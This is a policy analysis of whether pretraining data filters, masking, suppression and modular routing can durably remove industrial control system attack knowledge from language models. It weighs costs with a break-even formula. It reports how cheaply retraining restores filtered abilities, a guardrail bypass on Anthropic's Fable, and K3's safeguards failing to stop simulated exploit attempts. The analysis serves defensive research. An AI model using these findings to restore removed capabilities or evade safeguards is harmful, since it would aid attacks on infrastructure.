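The factor of 7,000 also comes from removing almost all medical language, including terms scattered through documents on other subjects. The industrial equivalent would be to remove every mention of controllers, valves and breakers. A narrow filter leaves those words in place, so the much smaller effect of removing whole documents is probably a better guide to what it would achieve. Even that experiment, however, targeted a whole field rather than a narrow topic.

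### Masking, which tolerates labelling errors

Some copies of an attack analysis will get past any classifier. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking, which limits what the model learns from those copies. The method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and deletes that part after training.

A model learns by adjusting its parameters after each batch of text. When the text is labeled dangerous, the method adjusts only the reserved part of the model. When the text is clearly harmless, the method switches the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. Text of uncertain status trains the whole model as usual.

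Unlabelled dangerous text also affects mainly the reserved part. Once that part has begun to specialise, it is the most useful part for predicting such text, so it receives most of the adjustments. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. The leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

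Shilov and colleagues also used masking to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Masking slowed learning on other subjects by about 5 to 6%. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 350 steps of retraining, compared with 50 after a leading unlearning method. Removal lasted just as long with a strict filter that also cut medicine, chemistry and environmental science, but masking kept more of those neighbouring subjects. The researchers expect masking to be as vulnerable as filtering to prompts that supply the removed information.

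Masking looks promising for a target with many near-copies, but an exploit and a test script are much harder to tell apart than Spanish and English. Knowledge of ordinary code for communicating with controllers might also end up in the reserved part of the model, because that code resembles attack code, and the developer would then delete both.

### Suppression during pretraining

A more aggressive method trains the model against the unwanted subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) first filtered out the most medical fifth of the corpus, then reused some of those documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction to make a batch of medical text harder for the model to predict.

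Each model was retrained on medical papers until it could predict them as well as an unfiltered model could. At 113 million parameters, a suppressed model needed about three times as many tokens as a model that had only been filtered. At about 1 billion parameters, it needed over 20 times as many (2.09 million against 0.10 million). Unlearning applied after filtering helped much less, and its benefit did not grow with model size.

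The ratio is impressive, but 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the model, and Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these amounts are small. An attacker could train on that much text in minutes.

Suppression also makes classification errors more harmful. If a filter wrongly removes a guide to testing safety controllers, the model just doesn't learn from it, whereas suppression would make the model worse at predicting that guide and probably others like it. In the medical experiments, the models also became somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep. PLC engineering is at least as close to industrial attack code as biology is to medicine, so a model's skill at it could decline more.

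### How much retraining is enough?

The experiments give very different figures for how long filtering lasts.

| Experiment | Model size | Unlearning | Filtering | Stronger method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, biology questions | 6.9 billion parameters | Less than a tenth as durable as filtering | Still resistant after about 305 million tokens | Not measured in the same way |
| Shilov and colleagues, Wikipedia biology | 254 million | Undone by 13 million tokens | Undone by 85 to 92 million | Masking, undone by 92 million |
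| Glarou and Jaggi, medical papers | About 1 billion | Undone by 0.15 million, when added to filtering | Undone by 0.10 million | Suppression, undone by 2.09 million |

Much of the gap probably comes from what each team measured. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model that had trained mostly on web pages. A model can improve quickly on this measure by picking up the style of medical papers, before it has learned much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on biology questions, which take more specific knowledge to answer.

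In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million. The effect of filtering out only this text lasted for 85 million tokens of retraining, so to undo it an attacker had to supply about 60% as much biology text as the filter had removed.

If a similar proportion held for industrial attack material, filtering would provide little protection. Suppose the 10,000 target documents in the earlier example, including copies, average 1,000 tokens each, for a total of 10 million tokens. At the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' attack, one graphics processor could retrain a 6.9-billion-parameter model on all of them in about an hour. Larger models would take longer, but a group capable of attacking a refinery could still easily afford it.

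The small number of documents makes a filter's results easier to check, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to retrain a model on what was removed. Filtering might still stop a person who does not know how to retrain a model or where to find the text. It would delay a competent group by about as long as it takes to gather the documents.

### GRAM and the problem of few tokens

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) so that one training run could produce versions of a model with and without knowledge of a sensitive subject.

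Each layer of a language model contains a large block of artificial neurons. Beside it, GRAM adds several much smaller blocks called modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on cybersecurity text, the main block and the cybersecurity module are both active. The module always learns from the text, but the main network learns from it only half the time. On general text the modules are usually off, but GRAM occasionally turns one on at random so that the main network learns to work with or without it.

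After training, the developer can leave the cybersecurity module on for a vetted user and switch it off for everyone else. An open-weight developer could delete it before release. Each module can be switched on or off independently, so four modules give 16 combinations of subjects.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language. At 800 million parameters, one GRAM model performed about as well as five separately filtered models and took a fifth of the compute to train. GRAM also removed much more knowledge than filtering did when half the training text had no label. With a subject's module switched off, the GRAM model predicted text on that subject as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model matched an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

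These results are only partly relevant to industrial attack code, because the cybersecurity text came from academic papers covering the whole field, and a large collection of general programming code stayed in the main network. Nobody tested whether switching the module off made the model worse at breaking into computer systems. The retraining attack used only about half a million tokens, to represent an attacker with limited resources.

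Each subject also had about 40 million tokens of training text, or 0.25% of the general corpus. In the earlier example, industrial attack documents make up one in 100,000 documents, or 0.001%, a share 250 times smaller. Many would also be copies, so the distinct material might come to only a million tokens.

Such a small target is a harder test, partly because the module would have far fewer chances to specialise, and until it did, it would not absorb the unlabelled copies that filtering misses. A model predicts an exploit script mostly from ordinary knowledge of Python and protocols, which the main network learns anyway. Only a few lines might be unique to the attack, and the main network could learn those from a handful of missed documents. The developer would also struggle to measure success, because removing so little text may barely change the model's average performance.

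An experiment with synthetic children's stories gives limited evidence of how topic size affects removal. Roland and colleagues divided a fixed amount of text among increasing numbers of topics, from 4 to 20, so each module had less to learn from. The removed topics remained clearly separate from the rest, but removal became slightly less complete. The smallest topics still made up about 1% of the corpus, so the experiment does not show what would happen with a topic that made up 0.001%.

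A developer could show the model its few attack documents many times. Roland and colleagues did this on a small scale, sampling their sensitive subjects three or four times as often as normal. But repeating exploit code until a module had thoroughly learned it would also make the full model more dangerous if someone stole it or a vetted user misused it.

### What Kimi K3.1 Pro lost, and when

Moonshot's removal of security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro is the closest thing to a real test. Maier explains that the company measured the effect using recently disclosed software flaws. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code despite the usual defences against exploitation.

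The share of tasks the model solved fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, so by the measure used earlier, about 10% of the ability depended on the removed data. The test may understate the effect, because a version that solves nine tasks in ten has little room to improve. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%.

Moonshot removed the security data from mid-training and reinforcement learning, which both came after the base model, Kimi K3, was pretrained. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking from the open web probably remained, since the later removal could not erase it. The experiment therefore measures how much a model gains from extra security data late in training when its base has already seen plenty, and it does not test pretraining filters.

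*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier model, K3, solved 33.3% of the same tasks. The new training raised that score by almost 48 points with the security data removed, compared with the 57 points it would have added had the data been kept. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore remained without the security data, and presumably came from general coding and practice at long tasks.

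Tests by US and British government institutes in July 2026 also suggest that K3's abilities were limited to begin with. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32% on a test of exploit development, but failed to run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models succeeded in an average of 20 of those tasks. K3 had presumably read a lot about such exploits in pretraining, but that was not enough for it to build one.

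Unlike Moonshot, the rival Chinese developer Z.ai rewarded its model for finding security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model got better at this as training scaled up. Security practice evidently helps, but Moonshot's figures suggest that a model that programs well can learn most of the skill without it.

Moonshot has not reported how much retraining it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points. The data was removed late in training and the model has kept most of the skill, so a short period of training on security tasks might restore the rest.

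### What carries over to industrial attack code

Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that filtering is much less suited to skills than to the precise facts O'Brien and colleagues had in mind, at least when a model can build the skill from ordinary programming. Industrial attack material contains both skills and precise facts.

| Part of the ability | Would a narrow filter remove it? | How an attacker could get it back |
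|---|---|---|
| Details of a published flaw in one controller | Probably | Paste the exploit module into the prompt |
| The design of a past attack, such as hiding a change from operators | Partly, because histories and advisories stay | Supply a technical report, or think of it independently |
| General skill at exploiting software | Hardly at all | No need, since the model keeps it |
| Knowledge of protocols, controllers and processes | No, because the filter deliberately keeps it | No need |

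The details in the first row are the best candidates for filtering. A model cannot derive from first principles that a certain version of a certain controller mishandles one kind of message. If only a few documents record the flaw and the filter catches them all, the model will lack that information. Filtering would help most against someone who asks a general question, such as how to disable a pump controller, and does not know which flaw to look for.

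But a skilled model may be able to find the flaw again. On Moonshot's test, the model needed the source code and a hint, and an attacker might not have the source code of a commercial controller. Without it, the flaw would be harder to find, but probably not impossible for a model that can analyse compiled programs. As models get better at finding flaws, a list of known ones will save them less work.

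The attacks in 2026 mostly misused normal functions, so they needed few of the details in the first row.

A filter would have its greatest effect on an older or smaller open-weight model with modest hacking skill, when the user cannot retrain the model and doesn't know what text to supply. For a leading model with web search and long prompts, the experiments suggest that the effect would be small and that a determined attacker could reverse it with few resources. These conclusions are inferred from experiments in other subject areas, and the paired industrial experiment could still overturn them.

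### Would a filtered model recognise a harmful request?

A model might need to know something about a danger to refuse to help with it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier work in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. They suspect this problem does not arise when a filter removes precise knowledge.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested whether models trained on filtered data could be taught to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical words replaced by placeholders refused about twice as many medical questions as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

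They think the successful model learned to separate familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. It could tell that a question was medical, but it struggled with finer distinctions, such as telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease.

Refusing whatever looks unfamiliar works poorly for industrial requests, because the vocabulary is familiar and the harm depends on the purpose. An engineer running a maintenance test and a saboteur trying to flood a building may both ask how to keep a pump running above its normal stop level. A model that followed this rule would help both of them, and might refuse an engineer with an unusual brand of controller.

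A narrow filter should leave enough for the model to recognise obvious attacks. News stories, advisories and general security writing would stay in the corpus, so the model would still learn that Stuxnet was sabotage and that people can die when safety systems fail. The harder cases involve code. The attackers who targeted Siemens controllers disguised their scripts as monitoring programs, and a model that had never seen attack code for controllers might fix the errors in such a script without noticing its purpose.

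This matters less for an open-weight model, whose users can remove its refusals anyway. A company that runs its own model could compensate by training a separate classifier on the removed documents and using it to check requests. The classifier used to filter the training data would be a natural starting point, although it would have the same trouble telling sabotage from maintenance.

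## Weighing the filter against its costs and against other candidates

A filter that only slightly reduces the danger may still be worth having if it costs very little. A break-even rule makes the comparison explicit. A developer should filter when

p × L × d > B + C

Here p is the yearly probability of a serious attack that the unfiltered model makes possible, L is the loss from such an attack, and d is the share of that risk the filter lastingly removes. B is the value defenders lose each year, and C is the yearly cost of filtering, including the damage to ordinary engineering help.

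The left side is a standard way to value a security measure, and Nieman Watchdog, a journalism website, gives the same formula in words. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) applies this kind of analysis to US counterterrorism spending after 2001. Mueller and Stewart calculated that the extra spending would have paid for itself only by stopping 167 attacks a year that would each have cost $1 billion.

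They also criticised a government scoring system that gave a site up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one. Because the points were added, a site could earn protection even if nobody would ever attack it. Someone who added up scores for the six premises could make the same mistake, approving a filter because severity was high even though dependence was zero. Multiplying the scores avoids this, because a zero for dependence makes the benefit zero.

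### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1%, L is $1 billion, and B and C total $1 million. The unfiltered model then adds an expected loss of $10 million a year, and the filter breaks even when d is 10%. If d is 5%, the filter saves $0.5 million and fails the test, while at 50% it saves $5 million and passes easily.

The value of d reflects both dependence and durability. If a quarter of the dangerous ability depends on attack material, but attackers who could restore that ability account for four fifths of the risk, the filter lastingly removes only 5% of the risk. On this simple view, d can't exceed dependence, so the filter in the example would need a dependence of at least 10% even if no attacker tried to restore the ability. Moonshot's removal of security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the model's success at writing exploits by about 10%.

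Changing one or two inputs moves the break-even point a long way:

| Case | Yearly expected loss without the filter | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | $10 million | 10% |
| p falls to 0.1% | $1 million | 100% |
| p rises to 10% | $100 million | 1% |
| L falls to $100 million | $1 million | 100% |
| L is $243 billion, as in the Lloyd's blackout scenario, and p is one in 100,000 | $2.43 million | 41% |
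| B + C falls to $100,000 | $10 million | 1% |
| B + C rises to $5 million | $10 million | 50% |

A tenfold error matters just as much in one input as in another, so the inputs that could be wrong by the largest factor deserve the most concern.

C, the cost of running the filter, is the easiest to estimate. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training. At that rate, filtering the data for a $100 million training run would cost less than $1 million, and the developer could reuse the cleaned corpus for later models. The cost of lost engineering help is harder to estimate. If 100,000 engineers each lost ten minutes a year because of gaps in the model's knowledge, and their time was worth $60 an hour, the loss would be $1 million a year, though an accurate filter might cost them almost nothing.

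L could range from the cost of a few hours without water to hundreds of billions of dollars, and it is related to p because larger attacks are rarer. A fuller calculation would add up the expected losses from attacks of different sizes, with a separate d for each. Small attacks on exposed controllers happen every year, but they mostly misuse normal functions, so their d is probably close to zero. The filter's benefit would have to come mainly from rarer attacks that exploit a published flaw or copy the design of an earlier attack.

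Estimates of p are especially weak. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted attacks, including one on infrastructure disruption. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm results. Nine security experts estimated AI's effect on one scenario and disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their models also estimate the effect of AI as a whole, and the part due to a few thousand training documents is even less certain.

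The least known inputs are therefore p and d, but a developer can measure d by training paired models. If d turned out to be 5%, the filter in the example would break even at a p of 2%, and the developer could ask experts whether a risk that high is plausible.

### Is the target unusual?

Calling industrial attack material an unusually good target implies that it compares well with other things a developer might remove. The table compares it with biological weapons knowledge, which developers already filter, and with exploit code for ordinary business software. The entries are rough judgements.

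| Premise | Industrial attack material | Biological weapons knowledge | Exploit code for business software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Modest harm so far, with disasters possible | An epidemic could kill millions | Mostly financial harm, but frequent and large in total |
| Few defenders | Probably thousands to tens of thousands of specialists | A limited group of researchers and health specialists | Millions of security staff, as well as many programmers |
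| Separability | Fair for exploits, poor for misuse of normal functions | Fairly good, if the filter may also remove some harmless biology | Poor |
| Dependence | Unmeasured, perhaps low | Substantial on tests of knowledge | About 10% in Moonshot's test, which covered only late training data |
| Durability | Probably low, because the text is short and public | Low against a capable attacker, though good training text can be costly to assemble | Probably low, because examples are plentiful |

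Industrial control system attack code is a better filter target than ordinary exploit code, mainly because fewer people need it. It is a weaker target than biology on severity and probably on dependence. There is less of it than of either alternative, which makes it easier to review by hand but also easier for an attacker to put back after filtering.

### The comparison with biology

Expected harm is far greater in biology than in industrial control systems. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated a 0.15% yearly chance that one person or a very small group causes an epidemic. The estimate rises to about 1% if future AI systems can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack, and nobody adds further safeguards. The increase amounts to 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion.

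That is 10,000 times the expected loss in the industrial example. Even if a biology filter cost $100 million a year, it would break even at a d of 0.1%. The estimate is very uncertain (the 90% range for the higher probability is 0.15% to 13%), but the experts and forecasters who reviewed it gave broadly similar figures.

Forecasters have also estimated how much other safeguards would help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Even with that AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept leading models closed and made them harder to manipulate, and DNA suppliers screened their customers and orders. Those measures would remove about nine tenths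 of the added risk without a filter. People who attack industrial systems don't have to go through a supplier that could screen them, but plants can take their controllers off the internet.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large outbreak after seeing the results of a laboratory trial of AI assistance. No one seems to have published a comparable forecast for attacks that depend on material about attacking industrial control systems.

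*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) suggests how well a narrow biological filter might work. Protein language models learn from strings of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. They are trained to fill in missing amino acids, and biologists can use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and others with viral proteins removed.

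Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the entries. The broadest removed 42 times as many entries, but at 650 million parameters its effect was only about 1.6 times as large. This is encouraging for narrow filters, although 0.11% is about a hundred times the share of industrial attack documents in the earlier example.

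Part of the reason for this success may not apply to industrial control systems. When the researchers removed some virus families from the training data, the model's performance on other families hardly changed, which suggests that it had learned about each family mostly from that family's own proteins. An agent attacking an industrial plant can apparently make up for missing attack reports with engineering knowledge and experiments on the controller, so it probably depends less on the removed text.

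The losses also varied widely between viruses, which the averages don't show. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three quarters of the largest model's loss on the fill-in task. Performance at predicting the effects of mutations fell almost not at all for the family that includes influenza. An industrial filter might similarly lower a model's average score by weakening its knowledge of one manufacturer's controllers but not others, so a developer would need results for each type of equipment.

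Retraining on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. That figure doesn't include the cost of finding suitable data, but most of the data is public. Much industrial attack material is also already on the web in a form that an attacker could use for retraining.

### The comparison with ordinary exploit code

Business software is harder to filter because explaining a flaw, demonstrating it and exploiting it are stages of the same work. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle security requests, divides each of its 430 tasks into these three stages. For a flaw in the programming language PHP, for example, an analysis explains what is wrong. A proof of concept confirms the flaw by making PHP crash under a testing tool, but gives an attacker nothing more. An exploit uses the flaw to gain something, such as unauthorised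 access. Public code collections often use the terms "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, so a filter can't rely on how programmers label their work.

The distinction between crash demonstrations and full exploits is less useful in a plant. A program that only crashes a PLC might stop a pump, which could be all the attacker wanted. That is a good reason for an industrial filter to remove both, and doing so avoids having to draw a line between them. The drawback is that people who test controllers lose the demonstrations too.

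Ordinary exploits probably do more total damage than industrial attack code. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, although much of that comes from fraud and stolen passwords. If exploit knowledge in a model added 0.1% to a $100 billion total, the expected loss would be $100 million, ten times the figure in the industrial example.

The cost to defenders rises even faster. If three million security workers each lost an hour a year, at $60 an hour, the loss would be $180 million. Even a d of 100% would save only $100 million, so no filter could pay for itself. If only 10,000 industrial specialists each lost that hour, the loss would be $600,000. This difference is the best argument for filtering industrial material separately from the rest of offensive security, but it holds only if the filter leaves ordinary engineering text alone.

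### Attackers can use another model

An attacker who finds one model unhelpful can switch to another. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's count, the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the exploit tasks, compared with 81.0% for K3.1 Pro, so an attacker able to run both could use DeepSeek's. In the break-even rule, p covers only attacks that the unfiltered model makes possible, so p is close to zero if another equally capable unfiltered model is already available.

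According to Maier, Moonshot argues in its defence that closed models released at least three months earlier are still better at hacking than K3.1 Pro. By this reasoning, a filter matters most for a model that would otherwise be the first to offer some ability without a company monitoring how people use it.

That benefit may not last long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months measured in 2025. If an unfiltered open rival caught up with a filtered model after six months, the filter could prevent at most six months of harm, and its break-even d in the example would rise from 10% to 20%.

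Developers could get more from the filter by adopting it together and sharing the classifier, which would also reduce each developer's cost. Governments may give them a reason to do so. The news site AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting AI tools that help find vulnerabilities, partly because of the risk to critical infrastructure. Older unfiltered models would still be available, so a joint filter could limit only what newer and more capable models add.

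### The same tools can censor

A government could use the methods that remove attack code to remove political facts. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, cite a report that Chinese AI companies filter "problematic" information from training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. They consider pretraining filters the most demanding form of control, because the censor needs access to the whole training process and a lot of computing power, but also the form that changes a model most deeply.

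They also say that when a state controls much of what people publish in a language, foreign models trained on that text can repeat the censorship without their developers intending it. A widely shared "clean" corpus could spread one developer's mistakes in the same way.

An industrial filter would add little to what censors can already do, since keyword lists and classifiers are common tools. The more serious risk is that the filter's scope will grow. Ball and Hackemann warn that governments may stretch the definition of harmful content on grounds of national security, and that argument is easy to make about critical infrastructure. A state accused of sabotaging another country's power grid might want the evidence filtered out of training data. A rule protecting news reports, histories and government advisories would guard against this if outsiders could check that the developer followed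 it.

Outsiders can't easily check what the filter removed, because a public list of every removed document would also tell attackers what to collect. A developer could instead publish the filter's definition of attack code, the number of documents removed and some harmless examples, and let independent auditors see the full list, which would be short enough for them to read.

### False assurance

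A small filter may make a model sound safer than it is. Moonshot truthfully announced that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but the released model still solved four fifths of the exploit tasks. An announcement that a developer had removed Stuxnet and Triton from its training data would sound even more impressive, though the model might attack controllers as well as before. A manager might then treat the filter as a reason to release a more capable model or skip another safeguard. Publishing the measured d and the remaining success rate would make this harder.

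The other worry is that filtering diverts effort from securing plants. Zhou and colleagues think that not knowing a target hinders attackers, but that AI is reducing this obstacle. They recommend limiting who can reach a controller and change its values. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, and they also stop attackers who don't use AI.

The $1 million in the example would pay for the Community Cyber Resilience Foundation to help about 50 utilities, at the roughly $20,000 it has for each. Protecting those utilities better might well prevent more harm than a filter with a d of 5%. But the choice is rarely that direct, because an AI developer's data team and a water operator can't do each other's work. The two options do compete when a developer has a fixed safety budget, or when officials accept a filter in place of money for utilities.

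### Open-weight and served models

The inputs to the break-even rule differ between an open-weight model and one that a developer serves from its own computers. For a served model, p is lower because the filter gets credit only for attacks that the developer's monitoring and account bans would miss. However, d may be higher because most users can't retrain the model freely and the developer can look for attack material in their prompts.

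Suppose other safeguards reduce p from 1% to 0.1% for a served model, and d is 50%. The filter then saves $0.5 million a year. It would save the same amount for an open-weight version without those safeguards if p were 1% and d were 5%.

The filter hinders defenders less when the developer serves the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests offering a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer wouldn't have to train the second version from scratch, because adding the missing content later is fairly efficient. B would then fall mainly on people who need the material but don't qualify for access.

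Safeguards on served models can also fail. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got around the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable and exposed the cyber abilities of the underlying model, Mythos. The US government responded with temporary export controls on both models. Any knowledge filtered out of the pretraining data would still have been missing after the guardrails failed, but the ability exposed here was general hacking skill, which a narrow industrial filter barely affects.

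In an open-weight model, refusals may offer little protection even before anyone removes them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Filtering therefore has weaker alternatives in an open-weight model, but its effects also have to withstand retraining.

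Active suppression during pretraining might raise d. Glarou and Jaggi found that making retraining harder by a given amount reduced general ability less in larger models, though all the models they tested were far smaller than today's leading ones.

Defenders also use open models. Moonshot argues that these models help more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Much of the software in industrial plants is of this kind. A utility may prefer a downloaded model because it can keep details of its plant private. If that model was trained without attack material, the utility would have to obtain that material separately.

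A developer may have to decide on a filter before it knows how it will release the model. Adding the material back for a served version is much easier than reliably removing it before an open release, so an undecided developer has an extra reason to filter first.
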